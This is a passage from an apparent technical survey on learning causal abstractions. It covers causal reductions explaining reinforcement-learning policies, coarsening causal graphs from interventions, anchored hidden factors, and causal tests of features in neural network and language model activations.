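∫ p(u − i) d(u) du = 0 for every push i.

The pushes shift the noise distribution p across the whole range of values, and the average of d is zero after every shift. A Fourier transform, which breaks a function down into waves, turns the integral for this average into the product of the transforms of p and d, so that product is also zero. The theorem assumes that the transform of p is never zero, as is true of a normal distribution. The transform of d must therefore be zero, and so must d.

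The theorem does not guarantee that an exact reduction exists, but Kekić and colleagues construct a family of systems that have one. They generated ten such systems at random, each with nine candidates and one outcome, and the method recovered the known solution with a loss close to zero.

The theorem offers less assurance for the control tasks because it requires pushes on all candidates, and in these tasks the pushes act directly on the actions but not on the states. Kekić and colleagues conjecture that infinitely many reductions could bring the original loss to zero when the pushes leave part of the range uncovered. The explanation of a particular policy therefore needs to be checked against the policy's behaviour.

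### A biased pendulum

In the first task, a policy has to swing a hanging pendulum upright and keep it there by applying torque. The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the policy has to build up momentum. Each run lasted 200 steps, and the pushes changed the torque during the first 75 steps. The outcome was the total reward from step 76 onwards, with penalties for leaning, for moving fast and for using torque.

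For one policy, Policy A, the heat maps separated pendulums that started on the right and swung clockwise from those that started on the left and swung anticlockwise. The first group earned more. According to conference slides by Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2026), *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain RL Policies*, the average reward was −28.01 for starts on the right and −30.38 for starts on the left, each with a standard error of 0.04. The task is symmetrical, so the difference comes from the policy. The comparison is fair because the starting positions were random. Anyone could have compared the two sides without the method, but they would have had to think of doing so. The earlier, linear method missed the asymmetry.

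Policy B had a different fault. Its intervention map suggested that more negative torque would raise the reward, especially near the end of the period with pushes. In recordings, the pendulum reached the top and tipped over in the positive direction, and the policy then drove it through another full turn. Negative torque at the top would counteract the tipping. The linear method also suggested more negative torque, since a change in one direction helps here. Adding that torque at the top and measuring the reward would be a more direct test.

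### A robot that swings too early

In the second task, a simulated robot arm with four joints and eight air-driven muscles has to hit a table tennis ball to a target on the other side of the table. The reward depends on where the ball lands or, if the arm misses the ball, on how close the racket came to it.

The heat map for the joint that produces most of the swing had two important regions. Rewards were high when the arm moved back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived, and low when the arm swung forward too early. The maps also indicated that balls were harder to return if they travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced closer to the net. As a check, Kekić and colleagues plotted the positions of 400 missed balls relative to the racket. More had passed above it than below, and more on the outer side than on the inner side. The linear method correctly identified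 the moments just before and during contact as the most important, but it did not show which positions of the arm and ball were good or bad.

The findings about the arm and the ball rest on different evidence, because a push on the muscles can change the arm's swing but not the ball's path before the racket touches it. The weights on the ball's position must therefore come from how that position ordinarily varies from ball to ball, as in passive data.

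The method requires a lot of simulation. For each policy, Kekić and colleagues used 100,000 different sets of pushes with 100 runs each. For a pendulum policy, these 10 million runs contain 2 billion steps, whereas training the policy took 1 million. The computing time was about 150 processor-core hours for each pendulum policy and 3,400 for table tennis. This many runs is manageable in a fast simulator but would be impossible on a physical robot.

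### Explaining behaviour without opening the network

The explanations describe patterns in a policy's behavior and identify which of them affect the reward. The method's data contain states, actions and rewards, but none of the network's activations, so it could not distinguish two networks that always chose the same actions but computed them differently. The heat maps can show that Policy A does worse on one side, but not which units are responsible or how to edit them.

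Other causal explanations of policies have the same limit. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) estimates how features such as the number of units of each type affect one another in a strategy game. Experts choose the features. The method estimates the effects from recorded games, without interventions, and assumes that the recorded features include every confounder. In a simplified version of the game, the resulting model predicted an agent's actions with 86.0% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for a decision tree, but this accuracy does not show that the arrows in the graph are right. Zhang and colleagues state that their graphs are meant to match the policy's behaviour, not to recover its internal reasoning.

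### Pushes compared with groups

Targeted Causal Reduction learns continuous causes, so it can handle quantities such as temperature, which may have too many distinct effects for the causal partition to simplify. The two approaches agree in the simplest linear case, where Y = a · X plus noise. Setting X to either of two micro-states with the same value of a · X has the same effect on Y, so each value of the learned cause corresponds to one of the causal partition's infinitely many groups.

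In the cholesterol example, an experimenter who tests micro-states might have to try thousands of combinations of LDL and HDL levels to find that the risk depends on LDL minus HDL. If the effects are known to be linear and the two kinds of cholesterol do not affect each other, three conditions are enough: one with no intervention, one that changes LDL and one that changes HDL. The smaller number of conditions is due entirely to the assumption of linearity, which does not hold for the switch panel.

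Small pushes also keep a system closer to states it reaches by itself, so the results are less likely to depend on states that never occur in practice. But they provide little information about how the system behaves further from its usual states. If the pushes in the ball experiment had been too weak to carry the ball across the hump, its velocity would have appeared to have no effect on where it came to rest.

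Finally, the researcher has to choose the outcome. Algorithm 1 can instead group detailed outcomes, and other methods learn several linked variables without a named target. A single total can hide important differences, since a policy that gets a pendulum upright quickly with a lot of torque may earn the same reward as one that takes longer and uses less. A researcher who cares about this difference can make torque use the outcome and fit a new model to the same recorded runs.

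## Discovering several linked variables at once

Targeted Causal Reduction keeps whatever affects the outcome the researcher names. Without a named outcome, a method needs another criterion for deciding which distinctions to keep. One option is to separate two variables only if some experiment affects one of them and not the other. Another is to assume that the parts of the system influence each other through a few hidden summaries, and search for them. Both options produce a causal graph with several high-level variables instead of a list of causes for one outcome.

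### Merging the variables of a causal graph

In *Coarsening Causal DAG Models*, Madaleno, Misra and Markham (2026) group variables rather than states. They assume the detailed system has a causal graph without loops, in which an arrow runs from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Merging variables gives a smaller graph, with an arrow from one group to another if any member of the first directly affects any member of the second. The merger counts as a coarsening only if the smaller graph has no loops either.

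In the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄, merging X₃ and X₄ gives the valid graph X₁ → X₂ → {X₃, X₄}. Merging X₂ and X₄ does not work, because the new group would both affect X₃ and be affected by it. Only consecutive variables in the chain can merge, which leaves 8 of the 15 partitions of four variables. For a chain of ten variables, 512 of the 115,975 partitions are valid. A graph without arrows allows every partition.

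Madaleno and colleagues prove that the valid coarsenings of any graph form a *lattice*, meaning that any two have a single coarsest common refinement and a single finest common coarsening. Splitting each group of the first partition along the borders of the second gives the common refinement. The result can't contain a loop, because following that loop in the two coarser graphs would reveal one there too.

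They also describe this lattice as a sublattice of the lattice of all partitions, which is not true in general. In a graph with only two arrows, X₁ → X₂ and X₃ → X₄, merging X₁ with X₄ is valid, and so is merging X₂ with X₃. But doing both creates a loop between the two groups, so the finest valid partition that includes both mergers puts all four variables in one group. The mistake does not affect their search, which starts from a single group and only splits groups.

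### Grouping by response to experiments

The chosen experiments determine how finely the search can separate variables. Suppose a heater and a window both affect the temperature of a room, which a thermometer displays. One experiment changes the heater and another changes the window. The temperature and the thermometer's reading respond to both experiments, while the heater responds only to the first and the window only to the second. The method therefore finds three groups: {heater}, {window} and {temperature, reading}.

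Another experiment on the temperature would not separate it from the thermometer reading, because both would change. Moving the thermometer's needle by hand would separate them. More experiments can split a group only if they affect some of its members and not others.

The algorithm, called RePaRe, needs one data set without interventions and one from each experiment. It does not require information about which variables an experiment changed directly.

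1. For each variable and each experiment, a t-test checks whether the variable's average differs from its average without interventions. This gives every variable a list of the experiments it responds to.
2. All variables start in one group. If some members have different lists, the algorithm picks a member and separates the variables with the same list from the rest.
3. After each split, it tests for arrows between the new groups, and between them and their neighbours in the graph. It removes the influence of causes it has already found, then checks whether any weighted sum of the variables in one group still correlates with a weighted sum of those in the other.
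4. It repeats the last two steps until all members of each group have the same list.

Grouping variables by the list of experiments that change them cannot create a loop. If one variable affects another, every experiment that changes the first should also change the second. An arrow between groups can therefore only go from a shorter list to a longer one that contains it, which also determines the arrow's direction.

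Loops can still arise while the algorithm runs, because the second step may pick a variable from the middle of a chain, leaving both its causes and its effects in the remaining group. The proof that the algorithm works does not cover this case. Picking a variable whose list contains no other list in the group would avoid the loop.

Madaleno and colleagues prove that RePaRe finds the correct groups and arrows with enough normally distributed data, under three assumptions. The groups must not have hidden common causes, effects between them must not cancel out, and every intervention must noticeably change everything downstream of its target. With a t-test, the change must be in the average, so an intervention that only makes a variable more erratic could go undetected. For data that are not normally distributed, they suggest more general tests, some of which would also detect changes in spread.

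The proof also requires each experiment to have a single target, an assumption missing from the theorem. The formal definition groups variables by which intervened variables lie upstream of them, while the algorithm groups them by which experiments they respond to. If one experiment heats two separate rooms, the definition puts the rooms in different groups, but the algorithm puts them in the same group.

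The method's main advantage is speed. It needs only one t-test per variable per experiment, and the slower tests for arrows compare groups instead of individual variables. The amount of data it needs is more of a constraint. In simulations with five experiments, systems of more than 50 variables needed over 10,000 samples per experiment for good results.

### The light tunnel

Madaleno and colleagues tested RePaRe on a physical device whose causal graph is known. The device is a tunnel with a coloured light source, two polarising filters that can rotate, and several sensors. They used 20 of its settings and readings as variables, with 10,000 measurements taken without interventions and 1,000 from each of five experiments. Three experiments changed the red, green or blue light, and two changed the angle of one of the filters.

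The algorithm sorted the 20 variables into eight groups, all of them correct:

- the red, green and blue settings, each on its own
- each filter's angle together with the measurement of that angle (two groups)
- five readings that respond to all three colours but not to the filters
- two readings from the last sensors, which respond to the colours and the filters
- six settings that none of the experiments changed.

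RePaRe found 80% of the true arrows between these groups and no false ones, in 0.13 seconds. It scored 0.89 on a measure that penalizes both missing and false arrows, while three established methods that draw a graph of all 20 variables scored between 0.47 and 0.62. But those methods had a harder task, because their graphs contain many more possible arrows.

When the researchers pooled the data into one experiment on colour and one on the filters, RePaRe found only half of the true arrows. It also grouped one measured angle with the last sensors, so a t-test must have given a false positive for colour. One false result is enough to put a variable in the wrong group, and a system with thousands of variables would need thousands of these tests.

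The six unchanged settings are grouped together only because no experiment distinguished them, and they would be grouped together even if each had a completely different effect. *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions* (Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) studies this dependence on the choice of experiments for variables that nobody can observe directly. It calculates how much of a hidden causal model can be identified from a given set of interventions, and describes what can be learned as a coarser model.

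### Consistency alone is not enough

RePaRe simplifies the graph but does not summarise the states of each group. A group of five sensor readings, for example, is still five numbers, so RePaRe's groups are not yet macro-variables. A full high-level model also needs a state map to compute the value of each high-level variable.

Interventional consistency alone does not determine that map when there is no outcome to explain. For example, a model whose only variable is always zero is consistent, because every intervention leaves that variable at zero in both the detailed system and the model. Targeted Causal Reduction avoids such empty solutions because its small model must include the outcome.

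Zhu, Mejia and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstraction*, exclude them by adding a second term to the consistency loss. This term favours high-level variables that capture as much of the variation in the detailed variables as possible. It resembles principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted sums that best reconstruct a data set. In their experiments, the preferred abstraction changed with the strength of the causal effects in the detailed system.

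The amount of variation is a questionable guide to importance. In the simulation of bars and neurons, half the neurons did not respond to the image but fired in a strong rhythm half the time. A method that favours large variations could devote a high-level variable to that rhythm. This may be reasonable for describing everything the system does, but not for explaining its response to images.

### Hidden factors between the variables

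*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, by Théo Saulus, Simon Lacoste-Julien and Dhanya Sridhar, replaces the preference for large variations with the assumption that, in the causal graph, low-level variables affect each other only through a smaller number of hidden *factors*. Each factor combines several variables into a summary, which in turn influences other variables. Romain Lopez and colleagues introduced such graphs in 2022 to make it easier to learn how thousands of genes affect one another. Saulus and colleagues use the factors as high-level variables.

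Suppose that X₁, X₂ and X₃ affect X₄, X₅ and X₆ as follows, where 1 means that there is an arrow.

| | X₄ | X₅ | X₆ | Feeds into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | Z₁ |
| X₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | Z₁ and Z₂ |
| X₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Z₂ |
| **Depends on** | Z₁ | Z₁ and Z₂ | Z₂ | |

Two factors account for all seven arrows. Z₁ summarises X₁ and X₂ and influences X₄ and X₅, while Z₂ summarises X₂ and X₃ and influences X₅ and X₆. Formally, the table A is a Boolean product,

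A = Q ◇ Rᵀ,

where Q records which variables feed into each factor and R records which variables each factor influences. An entry of A is 1 if at least one factor connects the two variables. Written out,

| Q | Z₁ | Z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 0 |
| X₂ | 1 | 1 |
| X₃ | 0 | 1 |

| Rᵀ | X₄ | X₅ | X₆ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Z₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This is the same pattern as the three buttons and three lamps in the discussion of Boolean rank. The smallest possible number of factors is the Boolean rank of A.

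X₂ feeds into two factors here, and X₅ depends on two. The method of Zhu, Mejia and colleagues would not allow this, because it assigns each low-level variable to only one high-level variable. According to Saulus and colleagues, the method also assumes linear effects, linear maps and shift interventions.

### Why the factors form a valid abstraction

If the true factors are known, Saulus and colleagues prove that they form an interventionally consistent model of the low-level system. To see how this works, suppose that Z₁ = X₁ + X₂ and Z₂ = X₂ + X₃, and that X₄ and X₆ are noisy copies of the two factors:

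X₄ = Z₁ + U₄ and X₆ = Z₂ + U₆.

Let a third factor, Z₃ = X₄ + X₆, influence some later variable. Substituting the equations for X₄ and X₆ gives

Z₃ = Z₁ + Z₂ + U₄ + U₆,

so the high-level graph has arrows from Z₁ and Z₂ to Z₃. If an experimenter now sets X₄ to 5, the high-level equation becomes

Z₃ = 5 + Z₂ + U₆.

Running the low-level system with X₄ = 5 and then computing Z₃ gives exactly the same result. The intervention map therefore translates setting a low-level variable into changing a factor's equation, which does not necessarily fix the factor's value.

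The general proof works through the factors in causal order. The earliest factors depend only on variables that no factor influences, so both routes give them the same values. If both routes give the same values for every factor that influences Z, they also give the same values for the variables that feed into Z, and hence for Z itself. The proof holds for any noise distribution and any combination of low-level variables that the experimenter sets.

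But interventions on the factors can still be ambiguous. In the example, raising X₁ by 1 raises Z₁ by 1 and leaves Z₂ unchanged. Raising X₂ by 1 has the same effect on Z₁, but it also raises Z₂. "Raise Z₁ by 1" is therefore ambiguous unless the experimenter specifies which variables to change or holds Z₂ fixed.

### Anchors

In practice, nobody knows the factors in advance, and different sets of factors can sometimes explain the same graph. The following table is an example from the proofs.

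| | X₄ | X₅ | X₆ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X₃ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Two factors cannot account for all six arrows, but three can, in more than one way. Each factor could represent a row and carry the influence of one cause to two effects, or represent a column and combine two causes into one effect. The graph gives no reason to prefer either description.

Saulus and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that every factor has *anchors*. An in-anchor is a variable that feeds into that factor and no other, and an out-anchor is a variable that depends on that factor and no other. In the earlier table, X₁ and X₄ are the anchors of Z₁, and X₃ and X₆ are the anchors of Z₂. X₂ and X₅ are not anchors, which is allowed because each factor needs only one anchor of each kind. The idea comes from methods for finding topics in documents, where an anchor is a word that occurs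 in only one topic.

Anchors let us read the factors directly from the graph. X₁ feeds only into Z₁, so its row (1, 1, 0) lists exactly the variables that Z₁ influences. The row of X₂ combines the outputs of two factors, so it contains the whole row of X₁ and more. In general, the in-anchors are the variables whose rows contain no smaller nonzero row. The same rule applied to columns finds the out-anchors, whose columns list what feeds into each factor.

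The last step is to match the rows with the columns. The arrow from X₁ to X₄ can only pass through a factor that has both as anchors, so the row of X₁ and the column of X₄ describe the same factor. The factorisation is therefore unique, apart from the order of the factors. Finding the Boolean rank of an arbitrary table is NP-complete, but if the anchors exist, comparing rows and columns is enough to find it.

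The second table shows why some graphs cannot have anchors. With three factors, each in-anchor's row would need a 1 in the column of its own out-anchor and 0s in the columns of the other two, but every row of this table has only one 0.

Knowing the graph does not determine the values of the factors. For example, doubling Z₁ and halving its influence on everything downstream leaves the low-level system unchanged. If the inputs to each factor combine linearly, or the factors have linear effects, the values are determined up to scale and an added constant. If neither is linear, any reversible transformation of a factor could be correct.

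These results assume that one can learn the low-level graph, which requires that the variables have no hidden common causes and that effects do not cancel out. Each factor also needs at least two inputs, which usually lets one tell the direction of the arrows even from passive data.

### Training the model

The training procedure learns the graph and the equations together. For each pair of a variable and a factor, it samples one of three options: the variable feeds into the factor, the factor influences the variable, or the two are not connected. The procedure can gradually adjust the probabilities of these options.

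For each experiment, the model computes the factors from their inputs and uses them to predict every low-level variable that the experimenter has not set. Training maximises the average log probability of the observed values. A factor that was always zero would not help prediction, so this objective replaces both the named outcome of Targeted Causal Reduction and the second loss of Zhu, Mejia and colleagues.

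The solution also has to satisfy three constraints. The graph must have no loops, it must not have too many connections, and every factor must have both kinds of anchor. To check the last condition, the method gives each variable i a score for each factor k,

sᵢₖ = Qᵢₖ × Πₗ≠ₖ (1 − Qᵢₗ),

which is 1 if i feeds into k and nothing else. For the first example, X₁ scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1 for Z₁, while X₂ scores 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. The scores for each factor must add up to at least 0.99, and a similar rule applies to out-anchors. During training, penalties for violating the constraints grow until the model satisfies them.

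In a neural network, signals travel only from earlier layers to later ones, so the method can replace the general test for loops with a simpler rule: everything that feeds into a factor must come from an earlier layer than anything the factor influences.

Saulus and colleagues also prove a limit on how inconsistent the learned model can be, which tightens as the model's predictions improve. The limit also depends on how strongly small changes in one variable can affect others. Errors can grow as they pass from factor to factor, so the guarantee may be weak for systems with long chains of factors.

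### Results on simulated systems

The simulated systems had 16, 64 or 128 variables and 3, 6 or 8 factors. Saulus and colleagues generated five random graphs for each setting, all with anchors, and gave the method the correct number of factors. For each graph they trained at least 60 models and kept the one that best predicted the validation data. They matched the learned factors to the true ones and calculated the correlations between them.

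The average correlation was 0.83 over the 13 settings in which a perfect score of 1 is theoretically possible. It fell to 0.63 when the inputs and effects of the factors were both nonlinear. A drop is expected there because the learned factors could be curved versions of the true ones.

A method that mixed up the factors would still score well above zero, so a score of 0.83 is less impressive than it looks. Random mixtures of the true factors had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.70 with the originals. In six settings with this comparison, the method scored between 0.73 and 0.93, so it separated the factors better than random mixing in every case, but only slightly in the worst one.

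Including interventions in the training data made little difference to the method's score. In one setting with 64 variables, it scored 0.81 with interventions and 0.83 without them. These systems contained no hidden confounders, which would be the main reason to need interventions, so the comparison does not show that passive data would be enough for a brain or an economy.

### Divisibility by six

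Saulus and colleagues tested the method on five small neural networks that they had trained to decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6. Each network received the digits of the number and had three hidden layers of 32 units. All five became almost perfectly accurate. A person might solve the task by checking that the last digit is even and that the sum of the digits is divisible by 3, so the researchers looked for factors corresponding to these two checks.

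The low-level variables were the 96 activations in the hidden layers. The training and validation data combined 200,000 samples from ordinary runs with 48,000 from interventions. For each unit in turn, the researchers replaced its activation on 500 inputs with values it takes on other inputs, and recorded what happened in later layers. But they evaluated the factors only on 1,000 ordinary inputs.

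They report results for three factors. They compared these factors with arithmetic concepts using ordinary correlation and a dependence score that also detects curved relationships. Both measures range from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The table gives the score of the best-matching factor for each concept, averaged over the five networks.

| Concept | Dependence score | Correlation |
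|---|---|---|
| divisible by 2 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| divisible by 6 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| divisible by 3 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| sum of the digits | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| divisible by 5 (control) | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| divisible by 7 (control) | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| divisible by 11 (control) | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The main result is an average dependence score of 0.72 for the expected concepts and 0.07 for the controls. The 0.72 is hard to reconcile with the table, where even the three highest scores average 0.58, so it probably overstates how well three factors match three separate concepts.

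The evidence is strong for divisibility by 2 but weaker for the other concepts. Every multiple of 6 is even, so a factor that perfectly tracked evenness would have a correlation of 0.45 with divisibility by 6. A factor with a correlation of 0.80 with evenness should reach about 0.36, almost exactly the 0.37 in the table. A factor that tracked the network's final answer would also correlate somewhat with divisibility by 3, even if the network never computed divisibility by 3 separately. As Saulus and colleagues point out, the sum of the digits scored hardly better than divisibility by 5.

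The controls are also a weak test, because divisibility by 5, 7 or 11 is almost unrelated to the correct answer. Any summary of activations that carries information about the answer should therefore score higher on the expected concepts than on the controls. Comparing the factors with summaries from a simpler method, such as principal component analysis of the same activations, would be more informative.

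The uniqueness theorem is little help in interpreting the factors. Each unit in these networks feeds into every unit of the next layer, so the graph of the hidden layers, taken literally, has only two factors, one between the first and second layers and one between the second and third. A single number cannot normally carry all the information in 32 activations, so the learned factors are at best approximations, and the theorem does not guarantee that an approximation is unique.

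Saulus and colleagues acknowledge that a poor match is hard to interpret, because the network may use a different strategy from the one a person would expect, such as a shortcut that works only for numbers below a million. They also note that their theory requires the correct number of factors, and they leave open what happens if the researcher chooses the wrong number. There is no obvious way to choose the number for a network whose strategy nobody knows.

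They have not yet tested whether changing a factor steers the network's answers. A test of the evenness factor could start with 9, which is divisible by 3 but not by 6. If the network uses the factor as expected, changing it from "odd" to "even" should change the answer to "divisible by 6". The same change should make no difference for 7.

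## Building variables from a neural network's activations

Saulus and colleagues learned their factors and the links between them in a single step, and in the divisibility experiment the training data included interventions. Much of the work on larger networks instead uses two steps: researchers first compress the activations into a list of candidate variables, usually without any information about effects, and then intervene on the candidates to find out which ones change the output.

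### Features of an image classifier

Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) tried building variables from the activations of image classifiers in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*. They saw no reason to treat individual neurons as the variables. For example, an engineer could insert two layers into a network, one that mixes the activations and one that exactly undoes the mixing. The activations between the two layers would be new combinations of the old ones, but the network would classify every image as before.

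Harradon and colleagues trained autoencoders at several depths of each classifier to compress the activations into a smaller set of features. Each feature is a map of where in the image some pattern occurs. The training penalised errors in the rebuilt activations, changes in the classifier's output when it ran on the rebuilt activations, and features that would be hard to interpret. It penalised changes in the output much more heavily than errors in the activations. The researchers also expected the compression to keep interventions realistic, because editing activations directly can produce patterns that no image would.

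To collect data, they independently set each feature to zero with probability 0.1 and recorded the later features and the output. They averaged each map to a single number and sorted the numbers into two bins. They then fitted a *causal Bayesian network*, a causal graph with a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. In the graph, each feature depended on all the features from the previous autoencoder.

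The experiments covered three classifiers: VGG19 on the Birds200 bird photographs, VGG16 on the Inria pedestrian images, and JN6, a small six-layer network, also on Inria. In the bird classifier, an early feature picked out heads and a later one body colour. Harradon and colleagues give effect sizes only for VGG16.

| Feature of VGG16 | Expected effect on the output |
|---|---|
| highest-scoring feature | 0.175 |
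| outline of a person | 0.097 |
| third-highest feature | 0.057 |
| feet | 0.0007 |

They do not say what the highest-scoring feature responds to. The outline had the largest effect of any feature in one image, at 0.13.

The score is the average change in the output's probability when a feature is set to a value instead of left alone, with each value weighted by its probability given the evidence. It is smaller than the difference between "on" and "off". Suppose a feature is on half the time and raises the probability of the output "person" from 0.1 to 0.9, a difference of 0.8. If the only evidence is that the output was "person", the feature was on with probability 0.9, and the score is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.32. By this standard, 0.175 is a substantial effect. The feature for feet has almost no effect, although a person would recognise it easily.

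The estimates depend on the fitted model. The experiments only set features to zero, so the effect of setting a feature to its upper bin is estimated from images in which it was naturally high. That estimate is correct only if the earlier features account for all the confounding, but averaging and binning have removed detail from those features. Harradon and colleagues do not report how well the model predicts new interventions.

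### What compression can leave out

Compression normally keeps whatever varies most, which may not be what affects the output. Suppose a layer has two independent units, h₁ with variance 100 and h₂ with variance 1, and the network's output is simply h₂. An autoencoder trained to minimize squared error while keeping only one number will keep h₁. Its average error is then 1, compared with 100 if it had kept h₂. This feature accounts for 99% of the variation in the layer, but changing it does not affect the output.

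A single intervention shows that h₁ has no effect, so the second stage can remove it from the list of candidates. But the second stage cannot add missing candidates, so it cannot recover h₂, which the first stage discarded.

Harradon and colleagues' method takes effects on the output into account when it compresses activations. It would avoid the mistake in this example, because an autoencoder that kept only h₁ would ruin the output. But a code with room for many features can preserve the output and still include features that hardly affect it, such as the one for feet.

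Comparing whole layers by their activations carries the same risk. In *Neural Networks Decoded*, Diallo, Belle and Patras (2024) change a network's inputs, record the activations in every layer, and merge neighbouring layers into one causal node if their activations are similar enough. If a layer passed on h₁ and erased h₂, its similarity to the previous layer would be 0.99995 out of 1 on the linear version of their measure. The method would merge the two layers, even though the second had removed everything that mattered.

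### Sparse autoencoder features as variables

In language models, the usual candidates come from a *sparse autoencoder*. It turns an activation x, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, into a much longer list z that consists mostly of zeros, and rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … .

Each zⱼ is a *feature*, and dⱼ is the direction that the feature adds to the activation. Standard training minimises the distance between x and x̂ while keeping most features at zero. Researchers then name each feature based on the texts that activate it.

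A feature is a macro-variable in the sense used so far, because many activations give the same value of zⱼ. To change its value to z′, an experimenter adds (z′ − zⱼ)dⱼ to the activation. Many experimenters leave the reconstruction error x − x̂ in place, so that removing it does not distort the result. Anything the autoencoder failed to capture therefore still affects the output, but none of the experiments manipulate it.

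Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training a sparse autoencoder provides only evidence of association. It shows that a few active features can reconstruct the activations, but not that this set of features is unique or that the features have any causal effect. A good description of when a feature activates does not show this either, and they cite work in which such descriptions scored well even on random structure. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) therefore distinguishes the words a feature detects from the words it makes the model more likely to produce, and tests both by intervention.

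Some researchers also arrange the features in a causal graph. In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) trained autoencoders with 256 features on the middle layer of GPT-2 Medium, using questions from three reasoning tests. They kept the 64 most often active features and fitted a linear model without loops, which gave graphs of 226 to 260 arrows. Their score divides the effect of zeroing a chosen feature by the effect of zeroing a random one. It averaged 5.65 for well-connected features in the graph, 2.48 for the most active features, and 1.03 for randomly chosen features.

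These numbers do not show that the arrows are causal. Meherab and colleagues calculated the effects inside their fitted linear model, not by changing activations in GPT-2, so a feature with many strong arrows automatically scores well. The features also come from a single layer. The network computes that layer's activations from the layer before, so zeroing one feature leaves the others unchanged. An arrow between two of them can only reflect something they share, such as an earlier cause.

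*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) provides better evidence, because it links features in different layers and runs the interventions in the model itself. The method builds a graph by connecting features that tend to be active together, extracts its connected components, and sets all the features in a component to zero. These components are plausible candidates for variables, but for most of the tasks, such as translating "love" into Spanish, only a few had significant effects.

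### One feature with many effects

A feature that does affect the output may affect it differently in different contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the model's scores for every possible next word changed. If the feature had one consistent effect, these changes would point in nearly the same direction.

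The experiments used the language model Gemma-2-2B and three types of autoencoder, each with about 65,000 features. One set of features helped the model identify a city's country. Another set was active throughout tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the text, applying a made-up rule, or translating.

| Features | Type of autoencoder | Number analysed | One consistent direction |
|---|---|---|---|
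| cities and countries | ReLU | 7,715 | 5 |
| cities and countries | TopK | 1,167 | 14 |
| cities and countries | Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 |
| copying, rules and translation | all three | 239 | 3 |

The effects of the city features more often had some simpler structure (14% of them for the ReLU autoencoder and 36% for TopK), usually spread over several directions. The effects of the other features were mostly diffuse, which makes sense for copying, because a feature that helps copy "apple" in one text and "car" in another has to raise the score of a different word each time.

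These features affected the network's performance. On one task, removing nine of them together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

A feature with an inconsistent effect can still be a real variable. Switch a on the panel is a cause of the light, even though its effect depends on b. But the results rule out a simpler picture in which each feature has a fixed effect and a person can predict what changing it will do.

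Features also differ in how hard an experimenter has to push them. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that this depends partly on how many other features have similar directions, which can be calculated without running the model. The rank correlation was at most 0.55 in magnitude. On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the same measures helped predict whether a feature would respond at all, but not how strong a push the responsive ones needed. Experimenters could use such measures to choose which candidates to test first, but they would still need to run the tests.

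### Splitting the space into independent parts

A sparse autoencoder may have one feature for "the previous word is *the*" and another for "the previous word is *under*". A single variable for the previous word, with many values, would be more natural. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, look for such variables by dividing the space of activations into *subspaces*, each with its own set of directions.

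The method relies on a variable's values being mutually exclusive. Suppose a layer has three coordinates. The first two together record one of three colours, and the third records one of two shapes. In the first two coordinates alone, every activation falls on one of three points. In the first and third, activations can fall on up to six points, because these coordinates mix colour and shape. The same number of activations is then spread over more points, so each one tends to be further from its nearest neighbour.

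Huang and Hahn therefore learn a rotation of the space that makes these distances as small as possible:

1. Rotate all the activations and cut the rotated coordinates into equal blocks.
2. Within each block, find the distance from every activation to its nearest neighbour, and adjust the rotation to reduce the total.
3. From time to time, estimate the mutual information between blocks, and merge two blocks if it is too high for their size.
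4. Stop when no two blocks need merging.

Distributed alignment search also learns a rotation, but it looks for a variable that a researcher has already proposed. The method described here needs no proposed variable, and its training does not use the effects of interventions. In a small artificial network that stored two groups of 20 features in 12 coordinates, it separated the groups almost perfectly.

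Huang and Hahn tested the method on GPT-2 Small using five pieces of information that earlier research had located in the network's computation, such as the previous word or the name of a sentence's subject. They used interchange interventions, replacing the contents of one subspace with those from a text in which only one of these pieces of information differed, and measured the change in the output. If the subspaces match the network's variables, nearly all of the effect should come from one subspace. They measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every subspace has the same effect and close to 1 if a single subspace accounts for the whole effect. Huang and Hahn regard values above 0.6 as satisfactory.

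| How the space was divided | Average of all scores | Average without adjusting for size |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Hahn's method | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| clusters of sparse autoencoder features | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| principal components, largest variation in the smallest subspaces | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| principal components, smallest variation in the smallest subspaces | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| random rotation | 0.21 | 0.35 |

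The first column includes versions of the score that divide each effect by the subspace's number of dimensions or its variance, since a large subspace could have a large effect just because of its size. The advantage over clustered features comes almost entirely from these adjustments. Huang and Hahn also report results for the settings that did best on these same five tests, so 0.71 is probably a little high. The poor results for principal components, which sort directions by how much the activations vary along them, fit the earlier point that variation is a weak guide to effects.

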